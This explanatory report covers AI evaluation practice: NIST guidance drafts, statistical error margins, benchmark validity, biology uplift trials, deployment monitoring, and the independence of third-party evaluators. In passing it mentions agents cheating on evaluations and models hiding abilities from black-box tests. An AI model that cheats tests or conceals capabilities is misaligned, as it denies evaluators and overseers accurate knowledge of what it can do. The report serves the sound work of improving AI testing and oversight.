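NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to let agents in cybersecurity tests install software and visit only approved sites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions. The old CVE-Bench prompt had in effect forbidden agents to download the target's source code, which a human researcher would often do. The new prompt allows this and states that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. However, programmers normally have internet access at work, so an agent's offline score may understate how useful it would be to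 them.

The review also found that CAISSI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISSI found no clear instruction on this in the benchmark's documentation and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had posted. Anyone comparing the scores would have assumed that the tests were the same.

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use. A model that refuses a task gets no points for it, even if it could have completed it.

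### The draft NIST AI 800-2

CAISI drew on its testing experience to write NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, released as a draft in January 2026. The first of its three parts covers defining the aim of a test and choosing benchmarks to match. The second covers designing the procedure, writing the code, running the test while tracking the results, and finding faults. In the third, CAISI advises evaluators to analyse results statistically, share the details and data, and limit their claims to what the test can support.

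Much of this is established practice, though often in fields other than AI. Software engineers routinely label versions of their code, and laboratory scientists report uncertainty. The draft's statistical advice draws on an older NIST technical note about measurement in general. According to a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) by researchers at Princeton University, the draft presents at least two practices as emerging, measuring worst-case behaviour and releasing transcripts. AI tools for reviewing transcripts are also new, and CAISI calls them "relatively nascent". NIST has not fully settled which practices are emerging and which already existed. CAISI asked readers for their views on this in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that accompanied the draft.

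The comment period on NIST's draft closed on 31 March 2026, but in early December CAISI's list of news and publications still included no final version. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July NAAIMES completed guidance based on the draft. Evaluators can follow the draft now, but a buyer who cites it in a contract is relying on a text that NIST may change.

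The Princeton researchers' main criticism is that the draft treats the number of runs per question as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Two models can both score 67 per cent, although one always fails the same 198 questions and the other fails a different set each time. The insurance company could send questions on the first model's weak topics to its staff, but this wouldn't work for the second model because its failures change from run to run.

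In their own study of 14 models, the Princeton researchers ran each task five times. They found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also found that one benchmark, which simulates customer service, had errors in its answer key, so an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident. When they used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own success.

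### The margin of error

If its 600 questions are independent, the insurance company can calculate a margin of error from just the score and the number of questions. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.67 × 0.33/600), or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, either way, so the company would report 67 per cent with an interval from 63 to 71.

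But the questions come in groups of six about the same policy. If the model misreads an exclusion clause, it may get several of them wrong, and the later errors add little new information. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *r* is the correlation between them. With six questions per group and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the 600 questions give only as much information as 240 independent ones. The interval becomes √2.5, or about 1.6, times as wide and extends about 6 points either way.

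Comparing two models that answered the same questions requires a different calculation, which uses the number of questions that only one of them got right. Suppose the questions are independent and a second model answers 426 of them correctly, a score of 71 per cent, which is 4 points higher than the first. If the second got 42 right that the first got wrong, and the first got 18 right that the second got wrong, the margin on the difference is about 2.5 points and chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests would give a margin of about 5 points, and the difference could easily be chance. The first calculation requires both models' results on each question, so nobody can make it from two published percentages.

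### These questions and others like them

The intervals so far treat the 600 questions as a sample from a larger population, but sometimes an evaluator cares only about the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all the questions of a similar kind that could have been in the test.

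The difference is easiest to see in a model that never changes its answers. If it gets 402 of the 600 questions right every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 67 per cent, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain because another 600 questions might have been harder.

Most models' results vary somewhat between runs. Suppose half of the variance in the insurance company's results comes from differences between questions and half from differences between runs. If the questions are independent, the margins of error are as follows.

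| Quantity | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±2.7 points | ±0.8 points |
| Generalized accuracy | ±3.8 points | ±2.8 points |

Repeated runs soon make benchmark accuracy precise. They help less with generalized accuracy, whose margin would stay close to 2.7 points even after a thousand runs, because the company would still have only 600 questions. A single run cannot separate the two sources of variance, and the usual formula applied to it gives ±3.8 points. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. It adds that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

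Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also tried a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the *generalized linear mixed model*. Its simplest version for right and wrong answers is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = model effect + question effect.

Here *p* is the chance that a given AI model answers a given question correctly, and the left-hand side is called the log-odds. Each AI model has a fixed effect, which is larger for stronger models. The question effects are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones.

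A model with an effect of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of answering an average question correctly. The chance falls to 50 per cent on a question with an effect of −1, where the log-odds are zero, and rises to 88 per cent on one with an effect of +1. Accuracy also depends on how widely the question effects vary. If half the questions had an effect of +2 and half −2, the same model would get 95 per cent of the first group right and 27 per cent of the second, an average of 61 per cent. To estimate generalized accuracy, the analyst therefore has to average over the whole range of question difficulty.

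Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues used mixed models to analyse the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the estimates were close to plain averages but had narrower intervals. The method also provided information that averages leave out, such as the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was especially hard for the AI models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

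The method can also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. In the second of the three benchmarks, a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on a task that involves spotting invalid arguments. Their results on the table problems were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more from question to question. A user could therefore look for the kinds of table question that cause trouble. This would be less useful for the arguments, because a model might judge the same argument correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

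These benefits depend on assumptions. The simplest version assumes that a question that is hard for one AI model is relatively hard for the others too. A model that is strong in physics but weak in chemistry does not fit that pattern, and neither does one trained on some of the questions. The insurance company would also need a random effect for each policy, because its questions are grouped by policy. NIST acknowledges that mixed models require more assumptions than plain averages, but adds that evaluators can check some of them against the data and may find faults in the benchmark while doing so. Both methods also need questions that represent the wider population, because analysis cannot correct for an unrepresentative set.

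### Whether the questions measure the right thing

Many benchmarks fall short at this earlier stage. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent review of benchmark validity, started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences. Keyword searches and screening reduced these to 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how it measured it and what its creators claimed.

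About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter included some questions chosen because they were easy to obtain, which can bias a test in unexpected ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

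Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence of validity was offered in 53 per cent, but the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

The percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same article averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it includes few of the agent tests that evaluators now rely on and none of the companies' unpublished ones. But there is little reason to think unpublished tests are better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites another review, conducted under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including misaligned incentives and failures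 of validity.

Published work addressed validity more often than it reported error bars, yet researchers are closer to agreeing on statistical standards than on validity. One reason is that statisticians can test their methods against a known answer. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues simulated test results using a true accuracy they had set, then checked whether each method recovered it. Nobody can set a model's true "reasoning ability" and check benchmarks the same way. The formula for a margin of error is also the same for chemistry and insurance, whereas judging whether the questions are suitable requires knowledge of the subject.

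Psychologists have worked on validity for decades, but AI researchers have adopted only part of that work. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the only validity conditions well known in language-model research are statistical: a test needs enough questions, a representative sample of them, and independence from the models that take it. Psychologists also expect a theoretical reason for the choice of tasks, and they check whether two tests built separately to measure the same ability give similar results. AI evaluators could do the same. If two "reasoning" benchmarks ranked the same models in very different orders, at least one would probably be measuring something other than reasoning.

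Government guidance so far reflects this imbalance. NAAIMES advises evaluators to justify their choice of benchmark, but it doesn't cover how to build a new one or interpret the results. A standards committee could require a margin of error with every score and specify how to calculate it. For validity, it could require evaluators to state their claim and their evidence, but people would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough. The insurance company could start by comparing its 600 questions with a few hundred that its customers have asked.

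## Measuring effects on people and on systems in use

Even if the insurance company's test questions matched its customers' questions, a score of 67 per cent would describe only the model's answers. Customers may leave out an important fact, misread a correct answer or believe a wrong one, so the company still wouldn't know whether they understood their cover better with the model than without it.

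A benchmark is also a poor way to find rare failures. If the model gives one customer in a thousand a seriously wrong answer, a test of 600 questions has a 55 per cent chance of missing it (0.999⁶⁰⁰). With 50,000 conversations a month, about 50 customers would get such an answer each month. CAISSI's research blog lists as an open question how well test results predict real-world performance, and notes that some results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting".

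### An uplift trial, step by step

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest public uplift trial so far in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested whether AI models helped beginners with the kind of work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

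The researchers were worried about novices working without expert help, so they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave everyone safety training and four hours of practice with AI models, then randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI and 76 to a control group without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, such as patience, so a difference in results comes either from the AI or from chance.

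The control group could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but the organisers blocked AI models and messaging. The AI would probably have looked more useful against a control group with only a textbook, and less useful against one that could ask an expert. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, most of them randomised controlled trials (RCTs). Control groups in uplift studies ranged from people with basic internet search to people with access to human experts. Deciding what a control group may use gets harder as ordinary software acquires AI features.

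The other group had the same online resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The organisers supplied everyone's laptops. Even so, four people in the control group later admitted to occasionally using AI, though leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

Participants had five tasks, starting with measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions.

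Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of the three central tasks. The people who judged success did not know which group each participant was in. Without registration, a team that measures many outcomes can pick the most striking one afterwards. If AI made no difference and a team tested 20 independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level, the team would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result.

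The main analysis kept everyone in their original group and counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having finished. Leaving them out would have weakened the randomisation, because the people who stayed may have differed between the groups.

### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

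The clearest difference on an individual task was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the control group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did at least slightly better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people contributed to every step and anyone who got stuck early also missed the later ones. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They conclude that the AI models did not substantially increase completion but were associated with a modest benefit.

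At the time, leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. Chat records help explain the gap. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on another task they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less impressed.

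These results apply to models from mid-2025, and newer models were already in use when the results were published in February 2026. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on a new model in about a day, but a new uplift trial needs new participants.

A smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), goes further and rejects the single yes-or-no test as a goal, arguing that "uplift" is too loosely defined. It recommends that researchers measure success at many points and record how people use the system. This detail would help a developer decide what to fix. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs one answer, and having many measurements makes it easier to pick a convenient one. A team can meet both needs by registering one main outcome in advance and reporting the other measurements as descriptive.

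### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10 per cent of people can do a task without AI, and evaluators want to know whether AI raises that to 20 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when none exists. They also want 80 per cent *power*, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

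Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. The bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so *n* is 7.84 × 25, or about 200 people per group and 400 in total. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People in each group |
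|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

The last row matters most for misuse, because the worry is often that AI will help a few more people do something almost nobody can do now.

Most trials are much smaller than this. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 55 people in each of two groups and a success rate of 10 per cent without AI, a trial has 80 per cent power only if AI raises the rate to about 31 per cent. The Active Site trial, with 76 or 77 people in each group, would have had roughly a 40 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. It would have needed about 200 people in each group for 80 per cent power to detect a difference as large as the one observed in growing cells.

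A finding of "no significant uplift" can mean only that the trial was small. This gives developers who want reassurance an incentive to run small, cheap trials, which are more likely to provide it. A reporting rule could correct this by requiring the interval around the result and the smallest effect the trial had a good chance of detecting. Readers could then see that Hong and colleagues' main result does not rule out a doubling.

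Their size also makes these trials expensive. A participant who attended every session at Active Site spent 156 hours there. On that schedule, 400 people would spend 62,400 hours, and paying them $25 an hour would cost $1.56 million, excluding the laboratory, materials and staff. In some fields the right participants cost too much to hire. For this reason, one of the interviewees had studied legal work with law students instead of practising lawyers. Trials about misuse always rely on stand-ins because nobody can recruit actual attackers.

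Access to models is a barrier, as well as money. Active Site's participants used models without safety filters, and outsiders can normally get such models only with the developer's help. Trials of dangerous skills are therefore realistic mainly for developers, government institutes and a few well-funded research organisations that developers trust. A university group can more easily study office work or teaching, especially if a company is already introducing a tool in stages. Employees who get the tool later can serve as the control group, provided that the company does not give it to the most enthusiastic ones first.

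### The draft guideline on uplift

On 24 November 2026, NIST released the first public draft of SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened a 90-day comment period. "SI" is the new federal term for AI.

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues, from July and August 2025, indicate where evaluators most need shared guidance. Interviewees suggested standard sets of permitted tools for control groups in common settings, such as academic research, so that trials of different models would at least measure uplift from the same starting point. They also wanted shared libraries of tasks, so that each team would not have to design its own.

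A less familiar problem is that the model can change during the trial. One interviewee noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. In a three-month study, early and late participants might be using different products. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends, but evaluators cannot arrange that without their help.

Participants' skill with AI can also affect the results. A complete novice may gain little from a model that would help the same person considerably after six months of practice. Evaluators can measure this skill beforehand and balance the groups, but they still have to decide whose skill they care about. A trial with today's users measures what they can do with the model now, not what people could do with it in two years, and one interviewee complained that readers often confuse the two. Participants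 also know whether they have AI, since a chatbot, unlike a drug, has no convincing placebo. Their expectations can therefore affect how hard they try.

Reporting looks like the easiest part to standardise. An interviewee said that developers' published accounts often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for the task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites CONSORT-AI, an existing medical checklist for reporting trials that involve AI. Secrecy is a harder problem for trials of dangerous skills. The teams behind three of the 16 studies did not expect to publish them, for security or commercial reasons.

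### Monitoring systems after release

Uplift trials still take place in settings that researchers control, so learning what happens when thousands of customers use a system requires monitoring it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), collects practitioners' and researchers' views on such monitoring. CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into themes. The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted passages from them in the same way.

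They arrived at six kinds of monitoring. The questions below show how each might apply to the insurance company's assistant.

| Kind of monitoring | A question for the insurance company |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the answers still as accurate as they were at launch? |
| Operational | Does the service keep working at busy times? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the answers? |
| Security | Can an attacker extract other people's details? |
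| Compliance | Do the answers follow insurance law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are customers as a whole better off? |

Software companies have long used automatic checks to see whether a service is running properly, and they later adapted these checks to older forms of machine learning. But Rao and colleagues say these tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI needs. Commercial products for monitoring AI are multiplying, and workshop participants asked whether anyone had assessed them.

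The main gap was the lack of trusted standards or guidelines for monitoring methods. Participants were often unsure what to measure and what to do when they found something odd. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the businesses that build products on it tell it. The public databases of AI incidents each have their own criteria for what to include. Close monitoring can also invade privacy, because the conversations that reveal most about a system's failures may contain medical or financial details. Reporting only totals protects users but hides detail that an investigator might need.

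Monitoring is also difficult for practical reasons. It costs money and needs skilled staff, competition encourages companies to release the next product instead of studying the last one, and models and the software around them change quickly.

One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. The insurance company could easily make this mistake. If an employee checks 100 conversations a week and finds good answers in 90 of them, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. A real fall to 85 per cent could go unnoticed for weeks. With 400 conversations, the margin would be about 3 points, but the checking would take four times as long.

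NIST AI 800-4 describes the problems but does not test any of the methods. The number of comments on a subject also partly reflects who came to the workshops. Still, human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security was more prominent in the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected human factors.

### ARIA and the TEVV-Athlon

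Organisations can see how people use a system before its full release. NIST launched its ARIA programme in 2024 to study AI applications in more realistic conditions. The model tests, red teaming and user trials in its pilot give different information about the same product. For the pilot's meal planner, a model test could check whether it correctly identifies dishes that contain nuts, and a red team could try to trick it into recommending one of those dishes to someone with a nut allergy. Only a trial with ordinary users would show whether people remember to mention their allergies.

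ARIA's scenarios came from NIST, and a hospital or an insurer would need different ones. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft, NIST AI 200-2, that helps organisations design their own. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework has four stages, starting from the organisation's objectives and ending with a custom assessment, the "TEVV-Athlon", in which the system goes through "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

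The insurance company might care most about whether customers understand their cover. It could run its 600-question benchmark, ask a group of customers to use the assistant and quiz them afterwards, and study a sample of complaints. The company would learn more from all three than from the benchmark score alone. If the model answered well but the customers did badly in the quiz, the company would know to work on the assistant's explanations.

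The comment period closed on 6 October. NIST asked whether the framework was flexible enough and which kinds of testing it left out. It also asked for views on the definitions of the four words in TEVV, which it is addressing separately in a zero draft. Two organisations could therefore both follow the framework and mean different things by "validation".

### One common test or one for each use

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the TEVV-Athlon as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". But NIST also runs a common test, the AI Technology Evaluation (the programme with hidden data), which gives developers who volunteer the same data, metrics and scoring. NIST says the aim is to help them understand how their models perform.

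People who favour tailored assessments argue that a general score does not predict how a system will behave in a particular job. In March 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and 17 other civil society organisations urged NIST to encourage benchmarks for specific fields, especially in areas such as housing and lending. A model can be accurate overall and still treat some loan applicants unfairly, and a general test may not include any loan applications. Many of the sources Rao and colleagues reviewed also say that suitable monitoring depends on what a system is used for.

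Results from tailored assessments can't be compared directly across organisations. If one insurer reports that 90 per cent of its customers got the right answer and another reports 80 per cent, the second may still have the better assistant if its questions were harder. Each new assessment also costs money, which small organisations may not have. An organisation that designs its own test can make it too easy, deliberately or not. Participants in the NIST workshops said that suppliers struggle to build shared monitoring tools when every customer calculates its measures differently.

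A shared test avoids much of this, but only by leaving out whatever is specific to each use. Developers may also focus their effort on the tasks in the test, even when the data are hidden, because they know roughly what the tasks are like.

Whether comparability or realism matters more depends on the decision. A buyer narrowing twenty models to three needs a common test, because running twenty tailored assessments would be impractical. A hospital deciding whether to let one of those three talk to patients needs evidence from its own wards, and comparability matters little by then. The choice is hardest for regulators, who want results that are comparable across companies and also reflect real use.

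A test for a whole field is a reasonable compromise. Insurers could agree on a few hundred questions about ordinary policies, hide the answers and let each company add its own questions. They could also agree on a control group and a few shared tasks for user trials. NIST's common test could accommodate something like this, since organisations can submit original datasets from their own fields. But its first three tasks all involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so for now the insurers would have to organise the test themselves.

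## Rules for evaluators, their access and their reports

Insurers that organised a shared test would still have to decide who runs it. A company that tests its own assistant can leave out bad results, and a firm it hires may do the same to keep a client. The hired firm would still count as a *third-party evaluator*, because it neither built nor sells the assistant. Customers would also want to know whether the firm was competent, how much access it had and who paid it.

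### What other fields ask of testers

Older fields have rules on these points. AI evaluation has few, and most are voluntary.

| Subject | A rule or practice in another field | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | US financial auditors may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit | Voluntary codes |
| Competence | Forensic analysts take proficiency tests | No accreditation or certification of evaluators |
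| Access | EU law lets researchers request data from online platforms | Usually a private contract with the developer |
| Records | Laboratories that test health software keep records for at least five years | No widely accepted rule |
| Payment and other interests | Scientific journals ask authors to declare them | Voluntary disclosure |

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) make a detailed proposal for the missing accreditation in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard for bodies that audit a company's AI management system, meaning its procedures and responsibilities. But an auditor could meet it without knowing how to measure a model's skill at hacking. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to take proficiency tests, in which the organiser already knows the right answer. For example, the organiser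 could plant a flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it.

Evaluators' records matter because others may need to check a result later. If an AI evaluator deletes its transcripts after publishing a score, nobody can search them for cheating. NIST requires the health-software laboratories it accredits to keep all records for the life of the certification edition plus at least five years.

Some evaluators have written rules for themselves. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes the rules of a team that assesses medical AI. The team's fees do not depend on favourable findings, and it fixes the scoring criteria before it looks at the system's answers. Applicants can correct factual errors but have no control over the ratings.

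### AEF-1 and its gaps

The closest thing to a common code is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), which Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues (2025) wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs this network. Transluce calls AEF-1 a standard on its *Governance* page, but it is a guideline because the forum issued it on its own authority.

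AEF-1 covers the evaluator's independence, access, resources, freedom of analysis and transparency. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and anyone who holds shares in the company directly, or has an immediate relative who does, should stay out of the evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues cite AEF-1 when they call for access to a system's intermediate states (the steps between a request and the final answer) and when they criticise developers for setting very short deadlines. Evaluators can use a checklist to publish which conditions an arrangement met.

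The forum has twelve members. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models, has published completed checklists with its reports.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compared AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in other fields and found several gaps. The checklist's employment question covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", not jobs they recently left, recent consulting contracts or pending job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" to the employment question although one evaluator was discussing a job there. METR disclosed the talks even though no specific question on the checklist covered them.

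AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI company that Anthropic had invested in the year before, as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

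An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced connections among the forum's members, their funders and the AI industry. Many members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and some of their staff used to work for AI developers. These ties do not show that any particular finding is wrong. A few more questions would close most of the gaps in the checklist, but evaluators would still fear losing access.

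### What evaluators may see and publish

Access varies greatly, even between the same evaluator and developer. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement. The evidence came mainly from Anthropic and from METR's earlier work. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

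That was published at the start of September 2026, and later that month the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators much deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes *embedded assessments*, in which evaluators could see internal systems and documents and talk to staff, much as employees can. The paper calls for these assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

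The evaluators responded with their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to choose evaluators they do not own, govern or have other significant business with. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The condition about other business could matter for Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, if Accenture does other work for Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo, itself an evaluator, warns that deep access may achieve little if the findings do not influence the developer's decisions.

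METR's next assessment of Anthropic went much deeper. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

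METR had this access and still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader could describe both of these assessments as "METR tested Anthropic", although METR saw far more the second time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show such differences. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of leading developers' safety and security claims, systems and practices, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

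| Level | What auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
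| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the audit's level and scope, auditors might need to see the model's internal workings, its training process, how the company divides its computing power, and records of management decisions, and they might also interview staff. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because a model can cause harm before release, for example if someone steals it or employees use it carelessly.

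Current assessments mostly fall well short of this. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most relied on public information and products anyone could use. Assessors without inside access often cannot tell whether a developer has softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that granted more access usually did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely became public. These developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

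Developers have tended to describe the purpose of outside assessment narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, presents it as a way to confirm a developer's own evaluations and claims and to add expertise, "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria. An auditor who only checks the company's chosen test may confirm that the result is accurate even though the test measures the wrong thing.

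Trade secrets are an obstacle to the higher levels. *Black-box* testing, in which evaluators see only what goes into a model and what comes out, cannot reliably detect an ability the model is hiding. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running the evaluation on protected hardware that would give evaluators selected signals from inside the model without revealing its parameters. Evaluators could then examine the model more closely, but they would still need interviews and documents to find out whether managers had ignored a warning.

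Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties better than most, but they would also benefit from demand for audits. Auditors' use of the levels also needs outside supervision, or an auditor could advertise AAL-2 after doing AAL-1 work. The proposal therefore includes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

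### Licensing private evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues describe in more detail how such supervision might work. They propose licensing private *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), ranging from large firms to small consultancies. Lawmakers would decide which uses of AI need verification, so the same model might need it for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

Suppose the insurance company's assistant begins to help decide claims, and the law requires an IVO to verify it. A designation and oversight body would already have approved certain IVOs for this kind of work. Each approval would cover only specified categories, so an IVO competent to assess classroom tutors could not automatically assess insurance assistants. The oversight body would not conduct evaluations itself.

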